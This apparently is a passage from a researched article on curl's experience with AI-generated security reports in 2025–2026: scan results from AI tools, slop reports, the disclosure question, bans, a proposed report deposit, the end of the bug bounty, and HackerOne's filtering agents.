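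Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been primarily marketing, and that the model was at best slightly better than earlier tools. But this was one scan, of code that Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already examined. He estimated that those three had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Those fixes left fewer easy bugs for Mythos to find. The next month, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, working with OpenAI, and listed 22 issues. *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 reported that the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

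The Mythos report also stated that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and it listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory-safety flaw in curl's HTTP/2 uploads, which she had found with the company's new OSS-Scanner. Unless the flaw entered the code after May, the Mythos scan had missed it. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released and, under a long list of conditions, run the server's code on the user's machine. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely and a crash more likely. The team still rated the severity as high, for the first time since October 2023, and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

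Stenberg (2026) wrote in *A curl audit by Aisle* that Aisle's engineers had 35 published CVEs in curl by 14 October 2026, more than any other group or individual. curl had published 188 in its entire history up to May. Aisle says that 18 of the 35 came out with the October release, after a single audit, and that it has found 160 other bugs, all now fixed. It attributes the results to a system of several AI agents working together. Stenberg also credited the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings, much as he had with Rogers.

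OSS-Scanner did less well in November, when curl confirmed five of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities, or 11 percent. Anthropic had rated one as medium and 44 as low, and the team lowered the medium one to low. The 11 percent is below the average for 2026, but curl had also become stricter. Stenberg explains that the team now dismisses many far-fetched problems that it would once have rated as low, so the figure is not directly comparable with April's 15 to 16 percent. He considered the findings high quality but complained that they were "way too eager" to claim a vulnerability. Many concerned situations that no user had ever run into.

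By October 2026, some opponents of AI were urging Stenberg to ignore "the slop", by which they meant any report made with AI. Doing so would have meant refusing all reports, since every one of the hundreds from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Stenberg also declined to call them slop. He wrote that the word implies content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad, and these reports were typically correct.

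## The disclosure question, the ban and the wish to charge

The measures in Stenberg's May 2025 post still allowed AI-assisted reports, since a correct report remained welcome even if a machine had found the flaw. Stenberg wished he could charge people for wasted time, but he did not introduce a charge.

### The question and the guidelines

Reporters who answered yes to the disclosure question were asked more questions. These questions work as a test because someone who has traced a flaw through the code can explain it quickly, whereas someone who has copied a chatbot's output has to go back to the chatbot. For example, according to Purdy, the curl team told evilginx that the patch for the malicious server did not apply to recent versions of the Python tool, and asked for a new one. evilginx answered a question nobody had asked ("What is a Cyclic Dependency?") and explained how to apply patches,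 but sent no new patch.

Reporters who admitted using AI had to answer follow-up questions, which they could avoid by lying. Hasnain Lakhani asked on LinkedIn what would happen when people simply lied, and expected an arms race in which projects would need tools to detect AI. Damian Mulligan, another developer whom The New Stack quoted, thought that people out to abuse the system would carry on regardless of a checkbox. Lying did not protect a bad report, since the team banned people for slop whatever they had ticked. In December 2025 Stenberg (2025) repeated his suspicion that AI had misled many people who then wrote their reports "in a human way", but he called this "just one theory".

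By April 2026 almost every reporter was using AI, so the answer to the disclosure question could no longer help the team sort reports. Stenberg wrote that reporters rarely named their tool or model, "and really, we don't care".

The AI guidelines of 15 May 2025 are calmer and more precise than the post. curl requires anyone who asked an AI tool to find problems to say so. This is narrower than the question on the form, which also covered people who had found a flaw by hand and let AI write it up. Reporters must check that the problem exists and works exactly as the AI described. Because generated reports are wordy and often contain invented details, curl also advises reporters to write their own, which requires them to understand the flaw first.

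The passage on security reports ends with the ban, which in this version applies to anyone who submits "made up fake reports", whether or not they used AI. The team therefore does not have to decide whether a machine wrote a report, which Stenberg often could not tell.

curl accepts pull requests (proposed code changes) made with AI if they are clear, documented and tested like any others. Contributors must have the right to submit the code, whether or not they used AI. As a rule of thumb, anyone whose use of AI is noticeable has more work to do. These rules are easier to enforce than those on security reports, which go straight to a person. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, explained that about 200 automatic jobs test each pull request and no maintainer needs to spend time on it until they pass.

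curl welcomes AI translation, but suggests that people mention it, since maintainers might otherwise wrongly dismiss their text as slop. The risk is real. Stenberg's signs of slop were perfect English, politeness and neat bullet points, and an honest report that has gone through a translation tool could easily have all three. Mentioning the tool gives the team a reason to read on, though this only helps reporters who have seen the guidelines, and an instant ban leaves little room for correcting a mistake. When someone on Mastodon asked whether another project could reuse the guidelines, Stenberg replied "Absolutely!"

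### The ban

In July 2025 Stenberg called banning new users "a rather toothless threat" because they can get around a ban by opening another account. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but that worries only users who have already built up a reputation.

The count of slop reports supports him. curl had received six in 2025 by the time of the May post, and in December a commenter on Stenberg's chart for the year put the number at 35. That is 29 more in about seven months, or roughly four a month, up from one and a half a month before the ban. The ban may have stopped some of the banned senders from sending more, but it evidently did not deter others. The commenter also noticed that the total number of reports rose in the same way with the 35 left out, so a ban on recognisable slop could not have stopped that growth.

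On 12 August 2025 Stenberg (2025) told the mailing list he hoped that banning and controlling users would work a little better on GitHub. When curl moved its reports there the following February, he found that GitHub's private reports lacked the direct "block user" option that its public issues have. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) listed features he would have liked, including limits on how often a person can report and a minimum age for accounts. He also thought projects might eventually need to share what they know about a reporter's past behaviour.

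HackerOne has since made it harder to start afresh. Lee (2026), the company's vice president of operations, says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that since the third quarter of 2026 people have had to verify their identity before reporting to a programme that pays. Programmes that don't pay, which by then included curl's, remain open to all.

### A price for reporting

Stenberg wrote in his post that he wished he could bill people who had wasted the team's time. Tobias Heldt, co-founder of the security company XOR, suggested that researchers instead put down a small deposit with each report and get it back if the report met a basic standard of informativeness. Heldt called these deposits "Security Report Bonds" and predicted that without them most reports would soon come from bots. Stenberg replied in May that this "could be a workable model", and that companies like HackerOne should perhaps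 take the lead.

The deposit could have been small. At the 2025 rate of one valid report in twenty, and with a reward of 500 dollars for a minor flaw, a report was worth about 25 dollars to its sender on average. If only valid reports earned a refund, a deposit of 26 or 27 dollars would have turned that into a loss. The deposit would have needed to be somewhat higher under Heldt's looser standard, and higher still for senders hoping for a larger reward. People who sincerely believed their chatbot would still have paid, at least the first time, because they expected to get the money back.

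By July Stenberg had turned against charging a fee. He conceded that a refundable fee would probably slow people down significantly, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and he said that "managing money is painful". In August he nevertheless put a contract or deposit last on a list of steps to try. In a January 2026 post he again opposed charging, because international payments and disputed charges would create extra work and a fee would shut out some people with real findings. He thought charging was a worse solution than dropping the bounty, but wrote that curl might need it later.

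Stenberg's objections about openness and paperwork are strong for a small volunteer team but weaker for a platform that already handles payments to researchers. He had first wanted such a platform to take up the idea of a deposit. A deposit would also have kept the reward for skilled researchers, who lost it along with everyone else when curl dropped the bounty.

### HackerOne and the AI filter

HackerOne allowed AI but treated hallucinated reports as spam. According to The New Stack's summary, the company required a report to be clear, accurate and actionable, however it was produced. curl's guidelines follow much the same principle. Stenberg and HackerOne disagreed about what the company should do for projects that received bad reports. He wanted "something stronger", including better tools for stopping them.

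Alex Rice thought that report quality was rising overall, but his fellow co-founder Michiel Prins said in TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* that HackerOne had seen a rise in false positives, flaws that look real but are generated by a language model and have no real-world impact. Lee's later chronology labels January 2026 the "Human-only submission era" and dates the start of AI-driven volume to February. Read literally, that contradicts both co-founders and curl's records, though February may well be when AI began to drive the growth across the platform.

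In *Don't bring slop to a slop fight*, Seth Larson (2025) objected to AI filters like the one Jim Clover proposed for curl. He described the real issue as subsidy, because investors were paying for generative AI and he did not want wider use to encourage them to pay for more. But one small project's use of a filter would hardly influence investors, and the hours saved could matter a great deal to its maintainers.

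HackerOne went ahead with filtering in 2026. According to Lee, its software agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that don't apply. The company says they match or beat its human analysts on these simpler decisions. A closed report goes back to a person if the researcher comments on it, and the project can also reopen it. This partly addresses the worry about losing real vulnerabilities, but only if the researcher notices and objects. The figures also concern clear cases, while the slop that took curl the most time was plausible enough to need an expert.

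### The end of the bounty

On 14 July 2025, the day Stenberg wrote that the bounty might have to go, Monnerat (2025), in *rethink the bug-bounty?*, proposed leaving HackerOne because it advertised the rewards too much. Patrick Monnerat was one of curl's most successful bounty hunters. That evening Stenberg (2025), in *rethink the bug-bounty?*, replied that the team had more or less agreed to wait a few months. The first step on the August list was to move to GitHub, the second was to drop the bounty if that was not enough, and the last was to add friction such as a deposit. Stenberg suspected that dropping the bounty "won't change things much".

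In December he posted the year's figures and wrote, "This is not working." He said the number of reports was rising sharply while their quality was falling sharply. curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over 100,000 dollars in rewards. Slop was one of three reasons Stenberg gave. He also thought that people were writing worse reports on their own, and that many reporters would argue at length for a finding but rarely help to fix anything. curl would keep banning people who sent slop and would ridicule them publicly.

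Prins told The Stack that there were ways to reduce AI-generated reports without ending bounties, but that open-source projects' openness and limited resources might make these harder to use. curl might soon have needed another source of bounty money anyway. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards for years, stopped that spring, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported.

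curl left HackerOne at the same time and took reports through GitHub's private reporting feature. This lasted less than a month. GitHub sent the full text of every report by email, which could leak an unpublished flaw, and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop. From 1 March curl again took reports on HackerOne, without payment.

### What ended the slop

Stenberg has given more than one explanation. In January 2026 he suspected that money was a big part of curl's problem. In April, when a reader asked what curl had done to improve the reports, he replied on Mastodon, as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That is literally wrong, since curl had stopped paying at the end of January, but it is a fair answer for March, the month the reader was asking about, when only the platform changed.

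| | Reward | Platform | Reports | Slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week at first, 3 or 4 by September | About a fifth by July |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | 8 in the month | Some |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | No longer a problem by April |

Eight reports in a month was far fewer than curl had been getting in the autumn. But the team had changed the reward and the platform at the same time, instead of one after the other as in the August list, so either change could have caused the drop. New reports came in as soon as HackerOne reopened, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026 described them as seemingly "just waiting for our Hackerone inbox to open up again". The platform change therefore probably caused at least part of the February lull.

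Slop did not stop during the lull either. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 mentioned that some had already reached the GitHub inbox, so a few people were sending it with no reward on offer. The team confirmed one of February's eight reports, but this is weak evidence about quality, because even at the 2025 rate of one valid report in twenty, there was about a one in three chance that at least one of eight would be valid.

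On 13 March 2026, Stenberg still said only that slop "*may*" have become less frequent. His *Daniel's week* of that date added that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. Reports then rose to double the 2025 rate, even though no money was on offer. That seems inconsistent with the idea that most people reported for the money, although those who did may have left just as others arrived.

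Other projects provide better evidence that the tools account for the improvement in reports. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that the kernel also received slop until "the world switched" about a month earlier, and that the AI-made reports had been real and good since then. Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and git, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. The poll was informal and reached only people who happened to see his question, but curl's decision about its own bounty can hardly have improved the reports sent to Firefox. The timing also fits the arrival of stronger models. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in its first tests.

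The reporters' habits support the same conclusion. curl had advised people to write their own reports, but in October 2026 Stenberg was still complaining that some left everything to the AI, including the communication. Reports ran to hundreds of lines. People were still pasting in AI output, as they had in 2025, but now it was usually correct.

Yet platforms where reporters can earn money kept receiving plenty of junk. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, said its queues had grown by more than 334 percent in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from researchers working in the traditional way. It blamed people who used AI agents to send large numbers of unverified reports. HackerOne's agents were also closing spam in late 2026. Better tools alone evidently did not end slop everywhere, so the loss of the reward may have helped keep careless senders away from curl. But the tools probably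 account for most of the change. The disclosure question and the ban explain little of it, since both were in force through the months of 2025 when slop was increasing.

### Minor flaws in public

The rule that took effect on 26 October 2026 applies to every report, whether or not AI was involved. Reporters must file low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub and use HackerOne only for high and critical ones. Reporters who are unsure of the severity can start on HackerOne, where the team will tell them what it is and, if it is low or medium, ask them to refile the report publicly. Stenberg wrote that over the last few years the team could quickly tell that more than 90 percent of submissions were below high, so the rule makes nearly all reports public. Public issues also have the labels and the block option that he had found lacking in GitHub's private reports.

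Whenever curl published a set of flaws with their fixes, researchers with AI tools searched the fixes for omissions and similar mistakes. Stenberg hoped that working on the fixes in public would bring extra help and let researchers do this search before the release. The team had also discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but a reporter can appeal such a refusal within the system, and someone else would then issue the CVE identifier. Stenberg instead intended to refuse more of the far-fetched cases, in which an AI combines options that no real application would use together.

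Stenberg thought researchers were unlikely to publish a serious flaw by mistake, because they almost never understate the severity of what they have found. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before users received a fix, and gave this as the reason for keeping high- and critical-severity flaws private.
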